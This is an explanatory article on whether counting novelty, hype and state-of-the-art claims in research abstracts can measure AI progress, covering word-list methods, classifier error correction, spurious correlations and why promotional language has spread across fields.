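# Can text mining of novelty and breakthrough claims in research literature signal real AI progress?

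## What a signal of progress in research papers would look like

Text mining is the automatic analysis of large collections of documents, often by counting words or phrases. Linguists use it to track how scientific writing changes over decades. AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year and often describe their results as novel, unprecedented or state of the art, so text mining might also show how fast AI is advancing. Forecasters would welcome such a measure because abstracts are free, have dates and go back decades, while good tests of AI systems are expensive and soon become too easy.

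In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted "sensational" words in abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. This broad class includes praise for a study's importance, rigour and scale as well as its newness. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, and novelty words alone reached about 2.2 times their 2015 level. Oh (2026), in *Position*, counted the accepted NeurIPS papers with "state-of-the-art" or a variant in the abstract and found 627 in 2021 and 1,611 in 2025. AI systems improved enormously over the same years, but that overlap alone doesn't show that the words track the improvement.

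### Four kinds of claim

Authors promote their work in several ways, and only some of them give information about results. The table has one invented example of each, from an imaginary paper about a speech-transcription program.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty claim | A statement by authors that their own work is new, first, or unlike what came before | "No earlier program transcribes two people who talk at once." |
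| Promotional language (hype) | Words that praise the work; neutral words, or none, would report the same thing | "We present a groundbreaking program for transcribing speech." |
| Spin | Reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data in the same paper support | "Our program sharply reduces errors for speakers with strong accents," in an abstract that omits the main test, where the program did no better than its predecessor |
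| State-of-the-art (SOTA) claim | A statement that a method scores better than all earlier ones on some benchmark | "Our program achieves state-of-the-art accuracy on the NoisyCalls benchmark." |

The definition of hype rests on a test from *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022), a study of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A linguist and a biomedical researcher read adjectives in context and classed a word as hype if they could delete it or replace it with a neutral one without changing the information in the sentence. "Groundbreaking" nearly always meets this test, but "novel" depends on the sentence. In examples from *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025), "novel" is redundant when a sentence describes discovering a novel gene, since nobody discovers a known gene, but it conveys a fact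 when a treatment uses a novel approach. Annotators for that paper judged 50 uses of each of eleven novelty adjectives in NIH abstracts. Among the cases they could settle, they classed "novel" as hype in 36% and "groundbreaking" in all, so a simple count of "novel" mixes factual claims with praise.

Readers have to compare a paper's wording with its data to recognise spin, whether it is defined broadly or narrowly. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, applies the term to any reporting practice that distorts interpretation and makes results look more favourable. Studies of clinical trials often use a narrower definition by Boutron and colleagues, which *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* adopts. It covers presenting a treatment as beneficial, or drawing attention elsewhere, when the trial's primary outcome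 showed no statistically significant difference. Millar and colleagues regard hype as one means of spinning, but authors can also spin a result in restrained language or write effusively about an excellent one.

### The level of capability and its speed

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested well. Researchers measure it mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The widely used MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that have no benchmark in common. The frontier model is the most capable AI model available at a given date, and a chart of its score over time is the usual way to show AI progress.

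Such a chart shows a level. If the frontier model scores 100, 110, 120 and 130 on a made-up index in four successive years, the level rises but the speed stays at ten points a year. If the scores are 100, 110, 130 and 160, the speed also rises, from ten points a year to twenty and then thirty.

The frequency of claims should track the speed of progress, because a paper that claims to beat the previous best is reporting an improvement. If progress is steady, each year brings the same amount of improvement to report, so claims should be no more frequent in the fourth year than in the second, however good the systems have become. Even under the most favorable assumptions, then, a rising frequency of claims is evidence that progress is accelerating, and a field that advances quickly but steadily would show no rise.

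This reasoning concerns the claim rate, which is the number of claims or promotional words divided by the amount of text or the number of papers. Rates can show quite different trends from raw counts. Accepted NeurIPS papers in Oh's data rose from 2,508 to 5,812 between 2021 and 2025, so the share of abstracts with the phrase rose only from 25.0% to 27.7%. At CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, the number of such abstracts grew from 885 to 1,184 while their share fell from 53.3% to 41.2%. If the share tracked the speed of progress, computer vision would have slowed down in those years, which is hard to reconcile with the image and video generators that appeared then.

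The rate of SOTA claims is also a flawed measure of progress, because a paper can claim SOTA for any new record, however small. If a field gains ten points in a year, researchers may publish that gain in ten papers that each add one point or in a hundred that each add a tenth of a point, and every paper can claim SOTA.

### A model of the claim rate

A simple equation holds these pieces together:

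claim rate = constant + *b* × (rate of progress) + rhetorical drift + noise

The constant is the claim rate in a field that is making no progress, where authors would still have to justify publication. The coefficient *b* is how much one extra unit of progress raises the claim rate. Rhetorical drift is change in the claim rate caused by something other than changes in the results, such as fashion, competition for places at conferences, or new writing software. Noise is the remaining variation from year to year.

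The constant drops out between any two years, so the change in the claim rate equals *b* times the change in the rate of progress, plus the change in drift, plus noise. For sensational words at NeurIPS, the claim rate rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per 100, an increase of 0.59. A large *b* with no change in drift fits that increase, but so does a *b* of zero with a change in drift of 0.59. More counting in the same abstracts cannot separate these two explanations, because it only measures the increase more precisely.

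On the *tracking view*, *b* is large enough to detect against drift and noise, so a forecaster can learn something from the count. On the *inflation view*, drift dominates and the count mostly reflects changes in scientific writing. *b* can still be above zero on this view, because real advances may well produce some extra claims, but too few to stand out.

### Where the two views disagree

If AI progress drives the use of novelty and breakthrough words, they should become more common in AI and stay roughly flat in fields without a comparable jump in capability. A general drift in writing norms should instead make them more common in nearly every field. Existing counts fit the second pattern better. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) found that promotional words became more common between 2000 and 2024 in all 23 fields it examined, including philosophy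 and history. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) found that 133 of 139 promotional adjectives became more common between 1985 and 2020 in journal abstracts from NIH-funded research.

The rise is uneven across fields, though, so it could still partly track progress. Rangarajan and Krishnan found slower growth in arXiv preprints from outside machine learning, with a gap that widened after 2022, and computer science now ranks first for promotional words in the data of Cunningham and colleagues. Subtracting the rise in other fields from the rise in AI would isolate the effect of progress only if writing habits had otherwise changed equally across fields, and they probably did not. Cunningham and colleagues found that words typical of AI-written text more than tripled in frequency in computer science between 2020 and 2024, but grew by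 only 50 to 60% in history, philosophy and sociology. In the four scientific fields where they made the comparison, abstracts with the most AI-typical words scored about 30% higher on hype than those with the fewest. Part of that difference arises because "groundbreaking" is on both word lists. Still, faster adoption of AI writing tools could explain the extra rise in computer science even if progress contributed nothing.

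The tracking and inflation views also disagree about whether bolder papers should be more novel by some independent measure. The tracking view predicts that they should be, while the inflation view predicts little relationship between boldness and novelty. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) assembled the kind of data needed to test this. For 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*, it used a language model to extract self-promotion from the introductions, scored each paper's novelty from the works it cites, and compared both with the published peer reviews. Among highly novel papers, stronger promotion went with more favourable reviews. If authors know this, those with something new to report have a reason to promote it, which would provide a mechanism for *b*. However, the sample contains only accepted papers, so it cannot show what happened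 to bold papers that reviewers turned down.

Even if the boldness of papers' claims perfectly matched their novelty within each year, rising boldness over the years would not necessarily mean rising novelty. If all authors made their claims bolder by the same amount every year, the most novel papers would still be the boldest, but average boldness would rise whether or not novelty did. Comparing papers from the same year cannot detect this drift.

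Timing offers another test. On the tracking view, the trend in the claim rate should change when the pace of progress changes, or somewhat earlier if new methods appear in papers before anyone builds them into a frontier model. Such a lead would be the most useful result for a forecaster. On the inflation view, the trend should change when writing habits or tools change. The clearest change in the counts comes after late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available. Both views can explain it, because the assistants were a visible jump in AI capability and also a new tool for writing abstracts. Evidence from mathematics slightly favors the inflation view, since the field uses few promotional words, yet Cunningham and colleagues found significant growth there too once the tools had arrived.

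### Why two rising series correlate

The correlation between the claim rate and a capability index would probably be close to 1, but that would be very weak evidence that the claims track AI progress. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when large values of one series coincide with large values of the other. This happens with any two series that rise over the same period, even unrelated ones, because both have their largest values near the end.

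The statistician Udny Yule gave the classic example of a spurious correlation in 1926, which Spanos (2016) reworks in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*. Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95. Yule imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the advance of science, and dismissed that explanation as nonsense. When Spanos removed the trend from each series and the dependence of each year's value on those just before it, the correlation dropped to 0.003. Attributing both better AI and bolder abstracts to "AI progress" is more plausible, but it relies on the same kind of evidence.

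Two unrelated series can appear correlated even without a steady trend. A random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, has no built-in direction. Yet the correlation between two unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, according to a calculation by Ernst and colleagues that Zhu and Xie (2026) cite in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*. Correlations of 0.5 or -0.5 are therefore common. More data does not fix this. Zhu and Xie simulated 2,000 pairs of unrelated walks with 5,000 points each and measured their association with distance correlation, a coefficient from 0 to 1 that also detects curved relationships. The coefficient averaged 0.500 for the walks and 0.025 for their individual steps.

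The test should therefore use year-to-year changes, checking whether the claim rate rose more than usual in years when progress *accelerated* more than usual. This test is fair but weak. Yearly data from 2015 to 2024 give only nine changes, and computing changes in the speed of a capability index magnifies small errors in the index. Failure to find a link in nine noisy points would not prove that *b* is zero.

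### From the advance to the forecast

The equation combines several steps, and information can be lost at each one. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to halve the errors in speech transcription. The advance first has to become a paper, and a company may keep it secret or publish it long after the product is on sale. If the laboratory does publish, it may describe the result soberly, while a rival team with a gain of a tenth of a percentage point calls its method unprecedented. A program then counts how often words from a fixed list, called a lexicon, appear in each abstract. The phrase "halves the error rate" contains no promotional adjective, so the advance may add nothing to the total, while the rival's abstract adds one. Later steps cannot recover the lost information, because even a perfect lexicon cannot find a result that the laboratory never published.

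The forecaster still has to turn the count into a probability, using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 50% probability that AI is accelerating, and judges that a rise in claims like the one at NeurIPS had a 90% chance of occurring if it is and an 80% chance if it is not. The second figure is high because such words have also spread widely in other fields. Both figures are invented but not outlandish. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the forecaster's probability from 50% to 53%.

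## How claims are found and counted

To count claims, researchers choose a set of texts (a corpus), search it for words or phrases, discard matches that mean something else, divide the count by the amount of text, and combine the results for each year. Choices at every step affect the size of the trend, and some can produce a trend even when authors' habits have not changed.

### Choosing the texts

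Most studies search abstracts, where authors promote their work most. The blog Absolutely Maybe describes a 2020 study by Ju Wen and co-authors that found promotional words to be a far greater problem in abstracts than in full texts. The pattern is milder within full grant applications. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports about one promotional word in every four sentences overall, but one in every three in the first and last 500 words. A series that switches from abstracts to full texts partway through would therefore show a drop in promotional language even if authors wrote as they had before.

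Some journals require abstracts to include headings such as "Originality/value". A program that counts the word "originality" would find a claim in every abstract with that heading, whether or not the authors made one. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) removed these headings and copyright notices before counting.

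Researchers also have to decide which papers to include. Oh counted only accepted conference papers. The NIH archive holds only successful applications, and Peng and colleagues found that funded applications contained more promotional words than unfunded ones. If reviewers come to favour bold abstracts, the claim rate among accepted papers will rise even if submissions stay the same. Preprints, which authors post without peer review, avoid this problem, but the mix of authors in a preprint corpus changes whenever a new group starts posting.

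### Building the list of 139 adjectives

The simplest search uses a fixed list of words. In *Marketing data*, an early study of twelve biomedical journals, Fraser and Martin (2009) started from adjectives they had noticed more and more often. A list chosen this way is almost certain to show an increase. Millar and colleagues instead took their words from the data, and other researchers have since widely reused their list.

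The researchers began with 901,717 abstracts of NIH grant applications from 1985 to 2020, totalling 355.8 million words. They used software to label each word's part of speech and kept only adjectives, the class that writers use most for evaluation. They then compared 1985 with 2020 statistically and found 1,888 adjectives whose frequency had changed by more than chance would explain.

The linguist and the biomedical researcher independently reviewed these candidates. They first removed technical adjectives and those formed from names. They then read sentences from 2020 containing the remaining adjectives, covering every occurrence of the rarer ones and a large sample for the common ones. They applied the substitution test from the definition of hype to each sentence. For example, in a sentence stating that developing "novel" drugs to sensitise tumours to radiation is of "crucial" importance,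 both adjectives are hype because removing them doesn't change the information reported. The list contains the 139 adjectives that were promotional in more than 30% of their uses.

The two readers' decisions at this stage had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the readers largely agreed about which adjectives belonged on the list. It does not show how an adjective is used in any single occurrence. Under the 30% rule, more than two-thirds of an adjective's uses can be neutral, and a simple count includes all of them.

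The procedure also favours words that were popular in 2020. The readers would have had no sentences to judge for a promotional adjective that had fallen out of use by then, and an adjective that was equally common in both years would have failed the statistical comparison. The list therefore probably overstates how much promotional language grew overall.

### When a match is not a claim

A word's meaning can differ between kinds of documents. In grant applications, "significant" usually means important. When Millar and colleagues later searched journal abstracts for the same 139 adjectives, they warned that "significant" there mostly refers to statistical significance. Machine learning would add more cases, because the list includes "robust", "scalable", "efficient" and "generalizable", which all describe technical properties that AI researchers measure. A robust image classifier, for instance,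 still works when the image is blurred or altered.

Other words can be miscounted because of the phrase around them. "Novel coronavirus" is the name of a virus, so a count of "novel" in medical abstracts would have jumped in 2020 whatever authors thought of their own work. "First" often marks order, as in "the first aim" or "the first weeks of therapy". Fraser and Martin dealt with such cases by hand, counting "major" in "a major role" but not in "the major binding site", and ignoring "vital" in "vital capacity", a measure of lung volume. They also skipped words that described other people's work.

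That last rule separates mentioning from claiming. Consider three invented sentences from AI abstracts:

- "Our method outperforms state-of-the-art methods."
- "We compare our method with state-of-the-art methods."
- "State-of-the-art models still fail at this task."

Oh's keyword search matches all three sentences, but only the first is a SOTA claim. The third reports a weakness in existing systems. Oh counts every match as a claim and warns only about missed claims, such as "our model achieves the best performance". If more researchers start testing existing models instead of building new ones, sentences like the third will become more common and raise the count.

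Stricter definitions give much lower numbers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 14 papers that reported results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It recorded a claim of improvement only if the text announced a state-of-the-art result and a table showed the new model's score in bold. It identified 119 comparisons between models but only 57 claims of improvement.

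Longer phrases remove some of the ambiguity. Kousha and Thelwall extracted 30,303 common three-word phrases from the abstracts of British journal articles. A language model cut these to 810 that might signal a novelty claim, and the two researchers rated each one independently, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.79. They kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "the first attempt", and dropped phrases such as "the first one". Of 98,820 abstracts, 17.5% contained at least one of the 282 phrases, while 97% of the NIH abstracts from 2020 contained at least one of the 139 adjectives. The documents differ, but the gap is so large that it must come mostly from how broad each list is. The phrase method still leaves errors because Kousha and Thelwall did not check individual matches in context.

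A language model, such as the one Yang and Zhang used, can read the context. In *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers labeled 2,300 sentences from the introductions of 87 computational-linguistics papers. They judged that 533 described the novelty of the paper itself, as opposed to earlier work. GPT-5, which also saw the two sentences on either side, agreed with the reviewers 89% of the time, only 12 percentage points above the 77% that a program would have scored by always answering "no".

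Models can also sort claims by type. The instructions in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) separate new methods, results, resources such as datasets, and newly posed problems. Sorting claims this way would help a forecaster, because a dataset can be original even if no AI system has improved.

### The annotation rules in *Hype or not?*

Batalo and colleagues tested how reliably people and programs can judge single occurrences. Their 550 sentences, 50 for each novelty adjective, came from abstracts of 2016 to 2020. A linguist and two computer scientists then worked through six questions:

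1. Does the adjective express a positive judgement? If not, as in "first step", it isn't hype.
2. Is it hyperbolic? "Groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" nearly always count as hype.
3. Is it gratuitous? An adjective that adds nothing is hype, but one that the sentence justifies is not, as in "innovative because no previous research" has done the same.
4. Does another word amplify it, as in "truly novel"?
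5. Does it stand beside another promotional adjective, as in "innovative and creative leader"?
6. If the case is still unclear, is the rest of the sentence promotional?

The annotators initially disagreed on 119 of the 550 sentences, with pairwise kappas between 0.60 and 0.78. They then discussed the disputed sentences, settled 106 and discarded the other 13, which raised the kappas to between 0.94 and 0.98. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar's conference summary of the same work, *Automating the Detection of Promotional (Hype) Language in Biomedical Research*, reports only the later kappas. The earlier ones better indicate how closely a new team would reproduce the labels, because people naturally agree more after discussing their differences.

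Of the 537 remaining sentences, 392 were hype. The researchers trained programs on four-fifths of them and tested on the rest.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), a general language model, with a broad definition of hype | 63.9% |
| Always answering "hype" | 73.1% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses word counts | 74.1% |
| Support vector machine using word embeddings (numbers that represent meaning) | 79.6% |
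| A person who had not seen the six questions | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, a general language model, with a broad definition of hype | 83.3% |
| BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled sentences | 86.1% |

The test set had only about 108 sentences, so BERT's lead over the person was about four sentences. The general models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. A more lasting lesson is that accuracy depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 73.1% when the researchers asked for a rating on a scale, so changing the prompt partway through a time series may change the count.

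The sampling makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Four of the eleven adjectives were hype every time, and they supplied 200 of the 537 sentences. In real abstracts these words are much rarer than "novel", which was hype in only 36% of cases and appeared in 36% of all NIH abstracts in 2020. A classifier for real text would therefore mostly have to label the difficult words.

Hype and novelty claims are different targets, which gives forecasters another reason for caution. A sentence that calls a study innovative and explains why makes a novelty claim, but the third question labels it "not hype". The second question can label an accurate description of a breakthrough as hype. For example, Batalo and colleagues mention penicillin, which really was revolutionary, but their rules would label that description hype. A program that removes hype could therefore delete an accurate report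 of a major advance.

### Three accurate statistics from one dataset

The NIH data show how much depends on the arithmetic done after matching. Millar and colleagues supplied the first and third rows below, and Peng and colleagues supplied the totals in the second.

| Statistic | 1985 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average increase per word, for the 130 adjectives that became more common | | | +1,378% |
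| Total density of listed adjectives, per million words | about 6,000 | about 13,000 | slightly more than doubled |
| Share of abstracts with at least one listed adjective | 72% | 97% | +25 percentage points |

The first statistic gives every adjective the same weight, however rare it is. Suppose a list has two words. One rises from 1,000 to 1,500 uses per million, an increase of 50%, and the other from 1 to 30, an increase of 2,900%. The average increase is 1,475%, but the two words together have become only 53% more common. In the NIH data, "sustainable" occurred once in 1985 and then rose by 25,157%. Six of the 130 words ("sustainable", "actionable", "scalable", "transformative", "transdisciplinary" and "impactful") account for about 43% of the 1,378% average.

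The total doubled over 35 years, which is growth of about 2% a year. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Promotional “hype” language has increased substantially in NIH grant applications* mistook this average for growth in the total, describing the rise of 7,690 words per million as "a nearly 1400% increase". An increase that large from 6,000 per million would have taken the total to about 89,000 per million, which is 85% of all the adjectives in the 2020 abstracts.

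The share of abstracts with at least one listed adjective behaves differently again, because it cannot exceed 100% and an abstract with ten of the adjectives counts the same as an abstract with one. The share had little room to grow from its starting point of 72%, and it rose to 97%. The same change looks much larger when measured by the share of abstracts with none of the adjectives, which fell from 28% to 3%, a drop of almost 90%.

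The share of documents with at least one listed adjective approaches 100% sooner when the documents are long. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022), a follow-up to the same team's study of grant applications, covers the documents in which the NIH invites applications. The total density of listed adjectives rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. But these documents average about 9,700 words, enough for some 75 listed adjectives even at the 1992 density, so the share with at least one would have been close to 100% throughout.

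The same pattern appears in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, which used the same list. The adjectives that became more common rose by 485% on average, while the number per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6 and the share of abstracts with at least one rose from 67% to 93%. Counts per abstract also rise when abstracts get longer. Total density is the best of these measures for a forecaster, because rare words cannot dominate it and it is far from any upper limit.

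Combining fields into one yearly figure can also mislead. Suppose 50% of computer-vision abstracts contain a SOTA claim, compared with 20% in the rest of AI. If vision shrinks from half of all papers to a quarter, the combined rate falls from 35% to 27.5%, even though neither group's rate has changed. Researchers can avoid this by calculating a rate for each field and holding the mix of fields constant.

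### Correcting for classifier errors

If researchers know how often a classifier is wrong, they can correct its count. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the classifier finds, and specificity is the share of texts without a claim that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate is made up of the true claims it finds plus its false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

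Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper, corrects a measured rate for a classifier's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that label text. If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 finds claims in 20% of abstracts, the estimator subtracts the false positive rate (0.05) from both the measured rate and the sensitivity, then divides 0.15 by 0.85 to get a corrected rate of 17.6%. In 1,000 abstracts, about 176 contain a claim, and the classifier finds 159 of them. It also wrongly flags 41 of the other 824, for a total of 200.

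The correction can be much larger. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, a language model labelled 23.9% of posts as promotional, but the corrected share was 15.0%. The result also depends on whose labels are treated as correct. The corrected share of educational posts was 19.5% using the agreed labels, 12.7% using one annotator's labels and 24.0% using the other's.

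Correcting an observed rate for classifier error is unreliable when the classifier is poor. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when this denominator is small. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected one. Even excellent classifiers produce many false matches when the target claim is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if only one text in a thousand contains the target, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand makes about half of all matches wrong. A search for claims of a true breakthrough would face this problem.

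Constant error rates cannot create a trend. When researchers compare two samples, false alarms largely cancel, but the measured difference is smaller than the true one. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows this with an example from drug discovery. The classifier with rates of 0.90 and 0.95 would show every change at 85% of its true size.

Error rates that change over time are a much bigger problem than constant ones because they can create a false trend. Suppose the true rate stays at 17.6% but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 because authors use the same words more often in neutral ways. The observed rate then rises from 20% to 24.1%. A researcher who corrects both years with the old error rates will report a rise from 17.6% to 22.5% that did not happen. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied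 them to 65,704 pairs, noting that this assumes constant rates. The assumption is riskier for abstracts written decades apart.

Vocabulary shifts, sometimes quickly. Millar and colleagues suggest that overuse is weakening "novel" until it means little more than "new". AI writing tools have sped up such changes. Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* reports that adjectives favoured by language models, including "seamless", "distinctive" and "lucid", became about 40% more common in computer science papers within months of ChatGPT's release. Of these three, only "seamless" is on the NIH list, so a count based on that list would catch only part of the change.

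The remedy is to have people label a new random sample from every year and estimate the error rates each time, but this takes many labels. With 100 claim-free abstracts a year and a specificity near 0.95, sampling error alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about two percentage points. That is nearly as large as the 2.7-point rise in the share of NeurIPS abstracts with "state-of-the-art" between 2021 and 2025. A thousand claim-free abstracts a year would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.7 points.

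## Why promotional words have multiplied

Promotional words have become more common in nearly every large collection of abstracts that researchers have tracked over several decades. Possible causes include competition between authors, the language funders use, changing norms and, since late 2022, software that drafts text. Each cause implies a different relationship between the frequency of these words and AI progress.

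### Forty years of biomedical abstracts

The best-known count, *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts* (Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte, 2015), searched for 25 positive words, such as "novel", "robust" and "amazing", in the titles and abstracts of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Between 1974 and 1980, an average of 2.0% of records contained at least one of the words. By 2014 the share was 17.5%. All 25 words became more common, and a large rise remained without the four that had grown most.

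They also made comparisons that most later counts lack. Twenty-five neutral words, such as "blood" and "patient", did not become more common, and 100 randomly chosen words did so only modestly. Longer abstracts are therefore an unlikely explanation, because they should contain more neutral words too. The same positive words became only 46% more common in published books between 1975 and 2009, so general English changed much less than abstracts did. Negative words such as "disappointing" and "useless" also spread, from 1.3% to 3.2% of records, which suggests that abstracts became more emphatic as well as more favourable. However, researchers don't fully agree on which words are neutral. The neutral list includes "significant", which Millar and colleagues later counted as promotional.

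Millar and colleagues counted their 139 adjectives in 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded research. Between 1985 and 2020, the adjectives that became more common together gained 5,335 uses per million words, about two-thirds of the gain in grant applications. The six that became less common lost only 137. "Novel" gained the most, 524 uses per million, and was about nine times as common in 2020 as in 1985.

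In orthopaedic surgery, longer abstracts explain most of the rise in promotional adjectives per abstract. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* covers 112,916 abstracts and reports that the number of listed adjectives per abstract more than doubled. It also gives the change in each category of adjective, both in uses per million words and as a percentage. These figures imply a total of about 8,500 per million words in 1985 and 9,400 in 2020, an increase of only 11%, so the average abstract must have roughly doubled in length.

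### Positive words that fell out of use

Vinkers and colleagues hand-picked the words they counted. In Nature News' *‘Novel, amazing, innovative’* (2015), the computer scientist Peter Sheridan Dodds cautioned that equally positive words may once have been common and then gone out of fashion. If authors had switched from "elegant" to "novel", for example, the count of "novel" would rise even if they praised their work no more than before. The NIH list cannot show whether this happened, because it favours words that were popular in 2020.

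Such replacement happened in the orthopaedic abstracts. Of the 139 adjectives, 87 became more common, 40 became less common and 12 appeared in neither 1985 nor 2020. "Novel" rose from zero to 105 uses per million words, while "first" fell by 237 and "successful" by 348. Novelty adjectives as a group became 4% less common, although a researcher who counted only "novel" would have reported a sharp rise in novelty claims. Some of the lost uses of "first" probably marked order rather than novelty, so the group's decline may overstate any decline in novelty claims.

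Broader word lists give a fairer test. *Has Psychology Become More Positive?* (Baes, Speagle and Haslam, 2022) applied a general-purpose dictionary with 620 positive entries to 829,701 psychology abstracts. Positive words made up 1.65% of the text in 1970 and 2.44% in 2017, an increase of 48%. The share of negative words rose by 41%. Even these figures reflect some changes of topic, because psychologists also study happiness. In the *Journal of Positive Psychology*, positive words made up 6.96% of the text of abstracts, about three times their share in the whole collection over the same years.

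Edlinger, Buchrieser and Wood (2023), in *Presence and consequences of positive words in scientific abstracts*, used dictionaries built for scientific writing to measure positive language in more than 2.3 million abstracts from psychology, biology and physics. Positive language grew over four decades by more than longer abstracts could explain. The differences between fields were small, with a somewhat stronger trend in psychology. If discoveries drove the growth, it should probably have been greatest in biology, which gained cheap genome sequencing in those decades.

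Dodds also said that the overall trend might well survive a fuller analysis, and positive language did increase on the broad lists too. The size of the trend is less certain. Positive language rose by about half in psychology, while the 25 handpicked words in biomedicine rose almost ninefold. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one measures the share of words and the other the share of records. Even so, a large multiple from a short list mostly reflects which words came into fashion.

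### The faster rise in AI research

In Cunningham and colleagues' data, business research used the most promotional words in most years from 2000 to 2024. Computer science then caught up, especially after 2022, and took first place. The ranking is weak evidence of boasting because the NIH word list used for the count includes technical terms. The change within computer science is more informative, since the field used those terms in earlier years too. The data cover only items labelled as journal articles, whereas AI researchers publish much of their leading work at conferences.

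Rangarajan and Krishnan found that sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words in nine years, an increase of 5,900 per million. In abstracts from NIH-funded research, an increase of about 5,200 per million took 35 years. The two word lists differ slightly, but both derive from the work of Millar and colleagues. The frequency of these words grew by almost 5% a year at NeurIPS, compared with about 2% in NIH grant applications.

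This speed fits the tracking view, because AI advanced faster after 2015 than most of medicine did. But in machine learning, words for scale, such as "massive", "extensive" and "diverse", grew fastest, reaching about 3.0 times their 2015 level, compared with 2.2 times for novelty words. Machine-learning datasets and models became enormous in those years, so "massive" may often be accurate. Such uses would reflect a real change in AI research, but they describe the resources that went into a system, not what it can do.

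### Competition, funders and norms

Vinkers and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that scientists believe they have to exaggerate to get published, but they cannot rule out that science has improved and deserves the praise. The number of papers in Cunningham and colleagues' data tripled between 2000 and 2024, so each abstract has more competition for readers' attention. Promotional language also seems to help, on average. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that these papers get both more citations and more public attention.

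In a selection of 20 high-impact journals, Vinkers and colleagues found positive words in 8.9% of records in 2014, about half the share in PubMed as a whole, and slower growth over the last ten years. Competition alone would not explain this, since it should make abstracts boldest in the journals that are hardest to get into. They suggest that stricter editors and reviewers may remove such words. Competition may still push authors to exaggerate, but how much of the exaggeration reaches print depends on who edits the text. The claim rate can therefore change simply because a field starts a new journal or overloads its reviewers.

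Millar and colleagues suggest that funders encourage promotional language. In a 2020 announcement, for example, the NIH asked applicants about their "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research", which gave them a reason to repeat such words. Applicants may then reuse sentences from successful applications in their papers. Consistent with this, Millar and colleagues found a significant correlation between yearly frequency in applications and in journal abstracts for 128 of the 139 adjectives.

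Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the series rise over the period. The researchers also compared applications and papers from the same year. A paper usually appears some years after the application that funded it, but they did not test for the delay that copying should produce. A comparison with orthopaedics gives better support. Over the same years, the total density of the same list of promotional adjectives rose by about 5,200 per million words in NIH-funded research but by only 913 in orthopaedic journals. The subjects differ, but a gap of that size is what one would expect if grant-writing habits carry over into papers. This cause is probably weaker in AI, because company laboratories do much of the leading research and do not have to apply for grants.

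Norms can also change without any particular reward, as authors learn to write abstracts by reading recent ones. Political scientists increased their use of positive words markedly, though much less than natural scientists did, and *use of positive words in political science language* attributes the increase at least partly to changing norms in the discipline. In psychology, positive and negative words increased in parallel, which also fits this explanation, since praise for results alone would not account for the extra negative words. Baes and colleagues suggest that expressive language of all kinds may have become more acceptable in abstracts.

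Promotional words can become more common even if no author changes style. Vinkers and colleagues found that authors in countries where English is not an official language used more positive words than authors in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. As the first group's share of all papers grows, the average use of positive words rises. This matters for AI, where China's share of published research has grown greatly.

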